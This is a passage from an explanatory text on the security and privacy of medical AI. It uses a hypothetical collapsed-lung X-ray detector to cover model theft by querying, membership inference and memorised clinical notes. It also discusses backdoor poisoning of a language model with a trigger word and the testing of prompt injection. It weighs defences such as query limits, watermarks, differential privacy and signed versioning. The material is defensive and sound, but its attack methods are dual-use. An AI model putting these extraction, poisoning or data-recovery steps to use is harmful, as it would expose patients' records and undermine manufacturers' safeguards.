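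A usable statement for the collapsed-lung detector, with invented figures, might read: "We tested 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, from three hospitals that supplied no training data. The detector found 94% of the collapses and raised false alarms on 6% of the other images. We then altered each image by at most 2/255 per pixel, using projected gradient descent with 100 steps and ten random starting points. The attack had full access to the weights and the input filter. On the altered images, the detector found 38% of the collapses and raised false alarms on 41% of the other images." Many manufacturers would hesitate to publish such numbers, but they are more useful to a hospital than "tested against adversarial attacks". The hospital can see from them that a radiologist has to read every image and that it has to protect the connection between the X-ray machine and the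 detector.

The equivalent statement for the language model would give the number of scenarios and runs, where the injected text entered, what counted as a success, how often the same unsafe output appeared without an attack, and the exact model version. Lee and colleagues warn that updates may change a model's vulnerability, so the manufacturer has to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.

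## Copying the model and recovering patient data from it

An attacker can also exploit the collapsed-lung product without altering any data. They can send it ordinary X-rays and use the answers to build a copy of the detector or check whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data, and both attacks can look like normal use.

### Stealing the file and copying by querying

The manufacturer sends the detector's weights to every hospital that buys the product, so the file is on the build server, the update server and at least one machine in each hospital. Anyone who steals the file has the exact model. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that an attacker may first have to break into part of the infrastructure.

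Model extraction only requires permission to use the product, or a stolen login. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats it as a separate threat from stealing the file, because the attacker never has access to the weights or the training data. It has four steps:

1. Collect suitable images, which don't need labels.
2. Submit some of them to the product and record its answers.
3. Train a new model to give the same answers.
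4. Compare the copy with the original on other images.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) separates two measures of success. Accuracy is how often the copy's answers are correct, and fidelity, or agreement, is how often they match the original's. If both models miss a small collapse, the copy's agreement rises and its accuracy falls. A competitor who wants to sell the copy cares about accuracy, while someone planning to deceive the original wants the copy to agree with it, even on its mistakes.

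### How good the copies are

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a model that classifies gallbladder ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. They had 15,800 unlabelled frames from public videos and submitted 5,000 of them to the model, which returned only its top answer for each, without a score. They trained a first copy on these answers, used it to label the remaining frames, and then trained a second copy on all the frames.

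The best copy agreed with the original on 80.3% of test images and was 73.0% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the original. Another copy reached 77%, and Raj and colleagues stress that this beat two radiologists, who scored 70% and 68%. The reported percentages match whole numbers out of 122, so the test set probably had 122 images and the copy got about nine more right than the better radiologist. A copy of a second model, which recognises COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, was much worse. It agreed with the original 71% of the time but found only 33% of COVID-19 cases, while the original found 83%.

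The researchers give no monetary cost. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) explains that counting queries leaves out the cost of training the copy, which makes it hard to compare theft with honest development. Theft probably saves money mostly on labels. *Migration of Deep Learning Models Across Ultrasound Scanners* (Soylu, Chandrasekeran and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that data account for 60% to 90% of the development cost of an average computer-vision product.

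Copying can work even without medical images. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 queries and one graphics processor to copy a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They altered everyday photographs so that the original would describe a wider range of abnormalities. The original scored 20.7 on a measure that compares a report's findings with those in a radiologist's report. A general-purpose model scored 0.7 before training on the original's answers and 15.6 afterwards. The copy reached three quarters of the original's score, but that score was low.

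### Rehearsing an attack on a copy

An attacker can use a copy of the model to prepare altered X-rays, so copying endangers patients as well as the manufacturer's income. RAND's *Model Extraction* calls stolen models "training ranges" for attackers. The manufacturer can't log activity on the copy, so the product may receive only one altered X-ray, the one meant to harm a patient.

Alterations calculated on the copy work on the original only if the two models respond alike to small changes, which agreement on ordinary images doesn't measure. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that alterations carry over. They used their copy to calculate changes to photographs, then sent the altered photographs to the original. Given an altered picture of a mushroom, the original generated a report of an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The alterations were large, however, and it is unclear whether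 changes too small for a radiologist to notice would carry over as well.

### Testing whether a patient was in the training data

Membership inference relies on models often being slightly more confident about records they trained on. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the standard test. The attacker already has the patient's X-ray and submits it once to get the product's confidence, p, then converts p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1. The attacker also trains reference models on similar data, some with the X-ray and some without, and checks which group's scores the product's score fits better.

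Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the average and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the X-ray, and μ₀ and σ₀ those from models trained without it. The probability that a model trained with the X-ray scores higher than one trained without it is

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is certainty. Suppose models trained without a patient's X-ray typically give it a confidence of 0.80 and models trained with it give 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the converted scale. The AUC is then 0.99, so the patient is almost fully exposed. If training raises the confidence only from 0.80 to 0.81, the AUC is 0.54.

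Newer versions of the test need only one or two reference models. Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models with a single ready-made reference model, using one query per X-ray and no training. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. The X-rays in the training data came from different hospitals than those outside it, so the attack may have been partly detecting the hospital. A real attacker could use the same difference.

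The harm from learning that a patient's data trained a model depends on which patients the training data covers. Identifying someone as one of the collapsed-lung product's 60,000 patients reveals little more than that they had a chest X-ray at one of 12 hospitals. If a model predicts the response to cancer immunotherapy, identifying someone in its training data reveals that they have cancer. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle warns that such information could affect a patient's insurance premiums.

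### Why average accuracy hides the exposed patients

Suppose two attackers each try to tell which of 10,000 people were in a model's training data, when half of them were. The first does very slightly better than chance on everyone. The second identifies 100 of the 5,000 members with certainty and guesses the rest at random. Both are right 50.5% of the time, but only the second has established that any particular person was in the data.

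The difference between the two attackers shows in their true-positive rates at a very low false-positive rate. If each may wrongly name only 0.1% of the non-members, or five people, the first correctly names about 0.1% of the members and the second about 2.1%. A low false-positive rate also matters because few of the people an attacker might test are members. In a group of 100,000 that included 1,000 members, an attacker with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly name 4,950 people.

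Knolle and colleagues found that even this measure can hide individual risk, because it describes all records together and usually comes from a single trained model. They trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, and calculated an AUC for every record. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record identifies the patient. Across seven datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency records, the attacks did little better than guessing overall, but each dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients.

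### Which patients are most exposed

Larger models exposed more people. On a collection of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but one in ten did with the largest, which was also much better at diagnosis. (This collection doesn't identify patients, so Knolle and colleagues counted each image as one person.)

Rare cases were the most exposed. Among the 1% most vulnerable mammograms, the share of extremely dense breasts was 755% higher than in the whole collection, and the share of findings suspicious for cancer was 1,179% higher, although the models only predicted breast density and had never received a tumour label. Among the 1% most vulnerable emergency records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were over-represented by 126%, Black patients by 31% and cancer patients by 18%. Most patients in these groups are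 outside that 1% and face much less risk.

Knolle and colleagues suggest that a model must fit unusual records individually to perform well on them. In the collapsed-lung product, the 300 images of small collapses in elderly women would probably be among the most exposed. Improving the detector for these women could therefore weaken their privacy, so a manufacturer should report how many patients in each group are highly exposed.

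### Reconstructing training data

In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover features of the training data that they don't already have. According to *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, the attacker submits a candidate input, observes the score, adjusts the input to raise it, and repeats this many times. This has recovered handwritten digits with more than 90% structural similarity when the model returned full-precision probabilities.

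The risk that model inversion poses to patients depends on what the model's categories represent. In face recognition, each category is one person, so the reconstructed image may resemble that person. A "collapsed lung" category covers thousands of patients, so inverting the detector would more likely produce a blurred, generic image of a collapsed lung. Inversion is therefore less of a concern for this product than membership inference, although the risk grows when a category contains very few patients.

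Language models can leak patient data more directly because they can reproduce their training text. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify this separately as data extraction. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a 9-billion-weight model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-practice patients. They then gave it varying amounts of information about a patient and had it write a clinical note. For generated notes that mentioned a diagnosis, the table shows the AUC for distinguishing patients who had the diagnosis from those who did not.

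| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician, practice location | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The details in the last row could all come from an appointment reminder. When prompts included them, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's records. To check that the results didn't just reflect predictions from age and sex, Ronaghi and colleagues compared these patients with similar patients whose notes weren't in the training data. The average AUC was 0.22 higher for the patients whose notes were.

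When a generated note said a patient had had an abortion, this was true 98% of the time, but about half of the test patients had had one. The share among all the training patients was 7.8%, and a rough calculation with Bayes' rule at that rate lowers the 98% to about 80%. The amount of exact copying also overstates the harm, since 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as lists of normal findings. Ronaghi and colleagues tested one model without the further training that chat products receive, so their results show that such leaks can happen but not how common they are. If the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung product tuned its purchased language model on hospital reports, it would need to run this kind of test before release.

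### Access control, encryption and less detailed scores

Strong logins and role-based access reduce the number of people who can steal the model file or query the product. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat such controls as making an attack step harder but still possible. Access control can't stop an attack by a customer who is supposed to have access. Encryption protects the file in storage and on its way to the hospital, but the hospital's computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so its administrator may still be able to copy them. Running the model on the manufacturer's servers keeps the file out of hospitals, but users can still query the model. Federated learning doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attack targets the finished model.

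A model that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged" takes more queries to copy than one that returns a detailed score, because each answer carries less information. The gallbladder experiment shows that copying is still possible. Withholding the confidence score would help more against the standard membership test, which requires it.

Some defences distort the model's answers to mislead anyone trying to copy it. Raj and colleagues tested three of them, and none worked consistently. One lowered the original model's accuracy from 89.3% to 80.3%, while the accuracy of a copy made from randomly chosen queries rose from 75.4% to 78.7%. Hospitals should not accept wrong diagnoses to protect a manufacturer's property.

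### A query limit for the collapsed-lung product

Suppose a hospital takes 150 chest X-rays a day and the manufacturer sets a daily limit of 200 queries to allow for busy periods. An outsider with a stolen login could use the 50 spare queries each day and would need 100 days to reach the 5,000 used in the gallbladder experiment. An insider could collect 5,000 answers in 34 days by recording those for the hospital's own X-rays, without sending any extra queries. Matching the 1,500 queries that Shen and colleagues used would take the insider ten days. A limit below 150 would leave some patients without a result.

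Copying the detector may take far more than 5,000 queries, but the size of its training set is a poor guide to the number. *Attackers Can Do Better* recommends counting queries per training image. Raj and colleagues used about four for each of the gallbladder model's 1,255 training images. At that rate, copying a detector trained on 200,000 images would take about 800,000 queries, or more than 14 years of the hospital's X-rays. But Shen and colleagues used fewer than one query for every 200 training images, even counting only one of their target's training sets. The manufacturer therefore can't promise that any query limit a hospital could work with will prevent copying.

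A limit on queries still slows outsiders down and gives the manufacturer a reason to investigate unusual use. Accepting only images signed by the hospital's own X-ray machines would also block public image collections. Neither measure works against a competitor who buys the device and can send it as many images as it likes in its own laboratory. Soylu and colleagues describe this scenario for ultrasound scanners. They transferred a classifier to another company's scanner with 98% accuracy, although the classifier only had to distinguish two blocks of artificial tissue.

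Query limits are almost useless against membership inference, which may need only one query about the patient.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone copied a model. The manufacturer could prepare 50 secret images, label each "flagged" or "not flagged" by tossing a coin, and train its detector to give those answers. An independently developed detector would match about 25 of them and would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of matching 45 or more. A suspect model that matched that many would therefore almost certainly be a copy.

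This kind of watermark is strong evidence against someone who stole the model file. It is weaker evidence of extraction, because someone who copies the model by submitting only ordinary X-rays never sees the secret answers, and the copy may not learn them. The watermark is also a backdoor that the manufacturer planted, so the secret images must look nothing like a real X-ray, and the manufacturer has to check that the watermark doesn't change any patient's result. Watermarks don't stop copying or protect the patients whose records trained the model.

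### Removing identifiers

Manufacturers often say they removed names and dates of birth from the training data. Removing them is necessary but doesn't prevent membership inference on images, because the attacker supplies the X-ray and already knows whose it is. AI Spectrum India's *MIT scientists investigate memorisation risk in the age of clinical AI* reports research showing that models can memorise individual patients even from de-identified health records.

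Removing identifiers probably helps more with clinical notes, because the most successful attack by Ronaghi and colleagues relied on names and dates that appeared next to the diagnoses in the training data. They didn't test de-identified notes, and they caution that occupation, place and family details can still identify a person. Automatic removal of identifiers also works less well for some demographic groups than for others.

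Clinicians often paste old text into new notes, so the same sensitive passage may appear in the training data many times. Of the copied passages that were both clinically revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Deleting the repeats before training would probably reduce memorisation, though Ronaghi and colleagues did not test this.

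## What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Even if a manufacturer removes names and limits queries, an attacker can test whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data, because each patient's images affect the detector during training. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset, and security researchers later noticed that the same limit should restrict data poisoning.

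### The definition

Imagine training the collapsed-lung detector twice, once on all 60,000 patients and once without one of them. Training involves chance, so each dataset can lead to many different models, each with some probability. Training is differentially private if those probabilities are nearly the same with and without that patient. In symbols,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results, such as all detectors that give a particular patient's X-ray a confidence above 0.9. One person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. This factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The limit applies to every patient, including those with unusual records, and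 to every attack, including future ones.

The second number, δ (delta), is a small probability added on top of the factor. It should be well below one divided by the number of patients. With 60,000 patients, a program that published the complete record of one randomly chosen patient would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/60,000 (about 0.000017), although it always exposes somebody. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) uses ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 and describes these values as common practice. For the collapsed-lung product, that δ is only slightly below 1/60,000, and one in a million would be safer.

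### Private training step by step

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each image in a batch, ordinary training calculates a gradient, the change to all the weights that would reduce the error on that image, and then applies the average. DP-SGD modifies this as follows:

1. Draw each image into the batch independently at random, with a small probability.
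2. Calculate each image's gradient separately. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, with a standard deviation of σ × C, to every weight's total.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. Add the privacy spent in this step to a running total, and stop when the budget is used up.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

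g̃ = (1/L) · (Σ g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I)),

where g_i is the gradient of image i, L is the expected batch size and N is the noise. In the earlier backdoor example, a poisoned image moved the weights 19 times as far as a correctly labelled one. If the limit were 4 on the same scale, clipping would reduce that to four times as far. The noise then hides much of what remains.

For step 5, simple addition gives a valid total, but one much higher than necessary. If each of 10,000 training steps has an ε of 0.01, the sum is 100, which is useless as a guarantee. Software called a privacy accountant gives a lower total by tracking the noise more closely. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 medical studies, gives the rough rule that the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. In this example, it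 would be about 1.

Querying the finished model doesn't increase the privacy loss, because queries don't use the training data again. Mohammadi and colleagues give this standard result in their section on theory, but elsewhere they write that repeated queries use up the privacy budget. Retraining does increase the loss. If the collapsed-lung manufacturer trains four successive versions on the same patients with ε = 3 each, simple addition gives those patients a total ε of up to 12.

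The exact algorithm matters when checking a differential privacy claim because, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains, variants of the method scale the noisy sum differently. Mohammadi and colleagues write the formula with the noise added after averaging. For a batch of 128 and the same σ, that would mean 128 times as much noise as adding it before averaging. The noise must also be unpredictable, since anyone who could reproduce it could subtract it.

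### One image or one patient

A differential privacy guarantee protects whatever the manufacturer counts as one example. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers with one radiograph as the unit, and they state that their guarantee does not cover a patient who contributed several radiographs. The library they used samples and clips single images, and one of their datasets has no patient identifiers.

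The collapsed-lung manufacturer has about 3.3 images per patient. With ε = 1 per image and δ = 0, a patient with three images has a guarantee of only ε = 3, and a patient with ten has ε = 10. Patients in intensive care tend to have the most X-rays, so the sickest people would get the weakest protection. To protect patients equally, the training program has to draw all of a patient's images together and clip their combined gradient. The same applies to clinical notes, because clinicians paste passages from one note to the next.

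The protected unit could be a whole hospital, which would limit what a dishonest hospital could do in federated learning. But with only 12 hospitals, the noise would have to hide a twelfth of all the data, and the detector would probably learn very little.

### What the limit means for a poisoner

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one patient's data, so it also limits the effect of a poisoned record. When δ is zero, one patient's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and the data of k patients by a factor of at most e^(kε). *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) credits Ma and colleagues with applying this to poisoning.

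| Poisoned patients | Largest factor at ε = 0.1 | Largest factor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 250 | 72 billion | a number with 109 digits |

If clean training had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a detector that misses small collapses in elderly women, poisoned data from ten patients could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, the upper bound is 22, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Limiting the increase to a factor of 2.7 with 250 poisoned patients would require ε = 0.004, far stricter than any privacy budget in the medical studies below.

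When D and D′ differ by adding or removing one person, altering an existing patient's record counts as one removal and one addition, which doubles the exponent and weakens the limit further. A nonzero δ also weakens the limit because it grows with the number of poisoned patients. At ε = 1, a δ of one in a million becomes about 1.3% for ten patients.

Razmi and colleagues call the general limit loose, and more specific calculations can give tighter ones. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates certified accuracy, the accuracy that provably remains after a stated number of changes to the training data. Its tests used only CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

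Differential privacy gives a guarantee about one patient, or about a few poisoned patient records if the privacy budget is very strict. It gives none against altered X-rays, prompt injection or false guidelines in the retrieval store, because these attacks happen after training. Someone can still copy a privately trained detector, although the copy reveals no more about the training patients than the original's privacy guarantee allows. An attacker may also learn facts about groups, such as the share of a hospital's patients who had a collapsed lung. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) say they know of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against this kind of inference.

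### Private training against planted backdoors

In practice, private training can stop more poisoning than the formula guarantees. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight language model on 67,349 examples to classify short texts. They planted a trigger word in some examples, trained with and without differential privacy, and repeated each test five times. The table shows the attack success rate.

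| Poisoned examples | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary texts was 95.8% for a clean model without differential privacy, and it fell by up to 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows from the limit for several records. The limit does weaken as poisoned records are added, but it can't explain the numbers. With 67 poisoned examples and ε = 8, the allowed factor is e^536, which rules out nothing, and yet the attack failed. The results at ε = 1 and ε = 8 are also very similar, although ε = 1 is a much stronger guarantee. Clipping and noise evidently suppress a few dozen unusual examples whatever the formal budget, but not thousands that all push the weights the same way. Waheed and colleagues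 cite one analysis that attributes the benefit to clipping alone, and another in which models trained with differential privacy were more vulnerable than ordinary ones.

A filter designed for the attack did better when there were many poisoned examples. It deleted words that looked out of place in the training texts and later inputs, and held the attack success rate to about 8% even with 3,367 poisoned examples. However, it only works when the trigger is a word that looks out of place.

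Earlier studies on images disagreed too. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites an experiment by Hong and colleagues as a successful defence, while Razmi and colleagues describe the same group's results on backdoors as not promising. In Razmi and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, more noise lowered both attack success and accuracy, but the accuracy lost for a given drop in attack success depended on the training algorithm and other settings, which may explain the disagreement.

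Razmi and colleagues also had success with private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE). This method splits the data among many separate models, has them vote on the labels of public images, adds noise to the votes and trains a final model on the results. A poisoner who reaches only one part of the data can corrupt only one vote. If the collapsed-lung product used one voting model per hospital, a dishonest technician would control one vote in 12, but with so few votes the noise would often change the outcome.

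None of these experiments used medical images, and Mohammadi and colleagues found that medical studies mostly overlook poisoning. Private training worked with 67 poisoned images and half worked with 673, and the collapsed-lung example has 250. The manufacturer would therefore have to measure the effect by running its own test with planted poison.

### Accuracy on medical images

These protections lower accuracy. Most studies report AUROC, the AUC for telling images with a finding from images without it, in percent. Mohammadi and colleagues report that in an early study by Ziller and colleagues, differential privacy lowered the AUROC of a chest X-ray model from 96% to 84% at ε = 0.5. In 2024, a larger study led by Tayebi Arasteh found a smaller decline on chest X-rays, from 89.7% without privacy to 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and 84.0% at ε = 0.5. On abdominal CT scans, the figures were 99.7%, 99.3%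 and 92.0%.

Accuracy fell more on other kinds of data. On skin photographs, it dropped from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that medical models often remain useful at ε near 10 but perform much worse near 1, especially when the dataset is small.

The 2026 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the starting weights. They fine-tuned the same network separately on each of five collections, 591,884 chest X-rays in total, to recognise four findings and the absence of any finding. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five collections; the columns for ε = 3, 6 and 9 are simple means of the published results.

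| Starting weights | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs | 85.7 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, trained privately | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 77.2 |

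A network pretrained on other chest X-rays has less left to learn, so the noise does less damage. With this pretraining, going from no privacy to ε ≤ 9 lowered performance by about four points, and tightening the privacy budget to ε ≤ 1 lowered it by only one more. Some of the four-point drop may have another cause, because the non-private runs trained on randomly flipped and rotated copies of the images and the private runs did not. The network had also already learned the same labels from other hospitals' images, an advantage that a manufacturer training a network to detect a new finding would not have.

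At ε ≤ 1, average sensitivity in the fourth row fell from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. If the collapsed-lung detector had the same drops, it would miss about 31 more of every 1,000 collapsed lungs and raise about 600 more false alarms per 10,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung.

The guarantee in the fourth row also has a gap, because private fine-tuning did not protect the patients whose 153,255 X-rays were used to train the starting weights. Training those weights privately as well, at ε = 7.93, closed the gap but lowered performance by about five more points.

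Training fewer weights helps preserve performance, because differentially private training adds noise to every weight it trains. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the network fixed and trains small additions to it, to train 2.2 million weights instead of 49.5 million. At ε ≤ 1, this roughly halved the performance loss on both collections, leaving results 1.8 points below ordinary training on one and 2.5 points below on the other.

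Computing time is a smaller problem. A private pass through the data took about twice as long as an ordinary one. At ε ≤ 1, models pretrained on everyday photographs needed nearly 40 passes to reach their best result, compared with a fixed 20 without privacy, so they needed about four times as much computation. The study's 125 main runs took 1,616 hours on one graphics processor, or about 13 hours each, which a medical device company can afford.

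### Patients in small groups

Clipping limits how strongly each image can influence the detector, and the amount of noise is the same however many similar images there are. The detector can still learn a common pattern from thousands of weak signals, but a rare pattern may be lost in the noise. DP-SGD cannot distinguish a rare disease from a small attack, so the 300 images of small collapses in elderly women are at risk for the same reason that 67 poisoned texts were harmless.

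Medical evidence on whether differential privacy harms some patient groups more than others is thin and mixed. In the 2026 study, patients aged 70 or over usually had the worst results. With a model pretrained on chest X-rays, the gap between the best and worst age groups widened only from 3.9 to 4.4 points at ε ≤ 1, but the worst group's AUROC fell by 5.9 points. With a model pretrained on labelled everyday photographs, the worst group lost 17.7 points, yet the age gap narrowed because the other groups got worse too. Reporting only the gap would make that model look fairer. In the 2024 study, the loss depended on how difficult the diagnosis was, not on the size of the group. Mohammadi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that checked for such differences, and the 2026 study looked only at age and sex, not at combinations such as elderly women.

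### Whether a large epsilon is worth having

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller and colleagues argued that differential privacy, even with a very large privacy budget, can make it impossible to reconstruct training images while barely reducing accuracy. They also argued that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

The argument against values of ε as large as 8 is that the definition of differential privacy then guarantees very little. At ε = 8, it allows an attacker who wrongly identifies 0.1% of the people outside the training data as being in it to correctly identify up to 99.97% of the people who are in it. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.27%.

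The inequality overstates the risk from DP-SGD, however, because it also covers methods that leak more. If δ is 0.00001 and the accumulated noise acts like Gaussian noise added once, which is a reasonable approximation after many steps, the same attacker could identify at most about 8% of the members at ε = 8 and 0.24% at ε = 1. Identifying 8% is still 80 times better than guessing. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite experiments in which some membership attacks succeeded against weakly private models.

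Much of the dispute over privacy budgets depends on which attack the manufacturer wants to prevent. Reconstructing an X-ray takes far more information than determining whether it was in the training data, so a budget that prevents reconstruction may not prevent membership inference. A large budget may be enough for the collapsed-lung product, where membership reveals little, but a model trained only on cancer patients needs a strict one because membership reveals the diagnosis. For very small datasets, there may be no budget that gives both adequate privacy and useful accuracy. In *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), protecting ten training images from reconstruction reduced accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

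Differential privacy with a large ε is therefore a worthwhile safeguard, provided the manufacturer tests it with attacks and doesn't advertise it as proof. The manufacturer should also try ε = 1 before settling for 8 or 9, since most of the accuracy loss may come from switching to private training rather than from lowering ε.

### What to report

The claim that a model was "trained with differential privacy" is uninformative without numbers. The federated-learning experiment in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) added as much noise as stable training allowed, but this was so little that the paper does not call it a practical privacy defence. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* recommends that researchers report the privacy budget together with the loss of performance, and not assume that privacy has no clinical effect. The figures in the last column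 are invented.

| Item | Why it matters | Collapsed-lung product |
|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | They set the strength of the guarantee | ε = 3, δ = one in a million |
| Unit, and how D and D′ differ | A guarantee per image is weaker than one per patient | One patient with all their images, added or removed |
| Stages covered | Unprotected stages can still leak data | Fine-tuning only; not the starting weights, the images used to set the cut-off or the purchased language model |
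| Total over all versions | Retraining on the same patients adds up | At most ε = 12 after four versions |
| Clipping limit, σ, sampling probability, number of steps, accountant | Others can recalculate ε | Listed in the technical file |
| Accuracy with and without privacy | It shows the cost to patients | Collapses found: 91%, down from 94% |
| Accuracy by patient group, with group sizes | An average hides losses in small groups | Small collapses in women over 70: 70%, down from 81%, on 200 images |

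The privacy budget (ε) should cover the whole training run. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also list the smaller budget used up to each run's best model, but they note that they chose that model after training had ended, so the guarantee is still that of the full run. An outside expert can use the settings in the fifth row to recalculate ε with public software, without seeing any patient records.

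## Versions, updates and recovery after an attack

Poisoned data can get past every check before release, so a manufacturer must also be able to work out which version of its product went wrong, withdraw it and find the patients it affected. This depends on model versioning, which means giving every released model a fixed identifier linked to its data, code and test results. The examples below assume that the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung product released version 1 in January 2025 and a new version every six months after that, and that 20 hospitals use the product, each taking 150 chest X-rays a day.

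### What a version record ties together

In its 2025 draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers to list any differences between the tested and released versions and to assess whether those differences affect safety. The agency wants to be sure that developers did not adjust the model after seeing the test data. Manufacturers need to document more than this after an attack.

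| Item | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Hash of the weights | Which model did the hospital run? |
| Training data | List of every image and label, with hashes and provenance records | Which images were new in this version? |
| Starting model | Supplier, version and training data | Could the fault have come with a purchased or downloaded model? |
| Code and settings | Training code, software libraries, random seed, cut-off for flagging | Can the manufacturer train this version again? |
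| Test results | Results by patient group; hash of the test set | What did this version get right at release? |
| Approval | Date, person responsible, FDA authorisation that covers the version | Who accepted it, and on what evidence? |
| Use | Installation date at each hospital; version number on every result | Which patients' X-rays did it read? |

For clinical studies, the FDA recommends recording, preferably automatically, which version of the device produced each patient's result. The version should also be recorded in routine use, because hospitals install updates on different days. If a hospital installed version 3 at some unrecorded point in a six-week period, nobody can tell which of its 6,300 X-rays from those weeks were read by version 3.

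The list of training images is cheap to store. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for 200,000 images fill about 6 megabytes. The images themselves, at 10 megabytes each, fill about 2 terabytes. They cost more to store and, as described below, are legally harder to keep.

Retraining a model on the same images with the same code usually gives slightly different weights, because the program processes the images in random order. Recording the random seed, the number that fixes those random choices, helps but may not reproduce the weights exactly. An auditor checking whether a model came from a particular dataset would have to retrain on that dataset and compare the two models' answers, since their hashes probably wouldn't match.

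### Signing a release

To sign a release, the manufacturer computes the package's hash and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The product at the hospital recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can make a signature that passes.

If an attacker poisoned a version of the model during training, it would still pass a signature check at every hospital, because the manufacturer would have signed it without knowing it was poisoned.

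A model's digital signature should cover its settings as well as its weights. Otherwise, an attacker could suppress many flags by raising the cut-off for flagging from 0.5 to 0.99, without changing the model file. Signatures also remain valid after the manufacturer withdraws a version, so an attacker, or a technician restoring an old backup, could reinstall a poisoned version unless the product also checks a signed list of withdrawn versions.

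### Monitoring and drift

A product can also perform worse after release because the conditions of its use change. Engineers call this drift. The FDA's draft lists causes to monitor, including changes in patients or in how common the disease is, shifts in the input data, duplicate or missing records, and changes in how people use the product. It warns that an attacker could produce drift deliberately by shifting the input data slightly over time.

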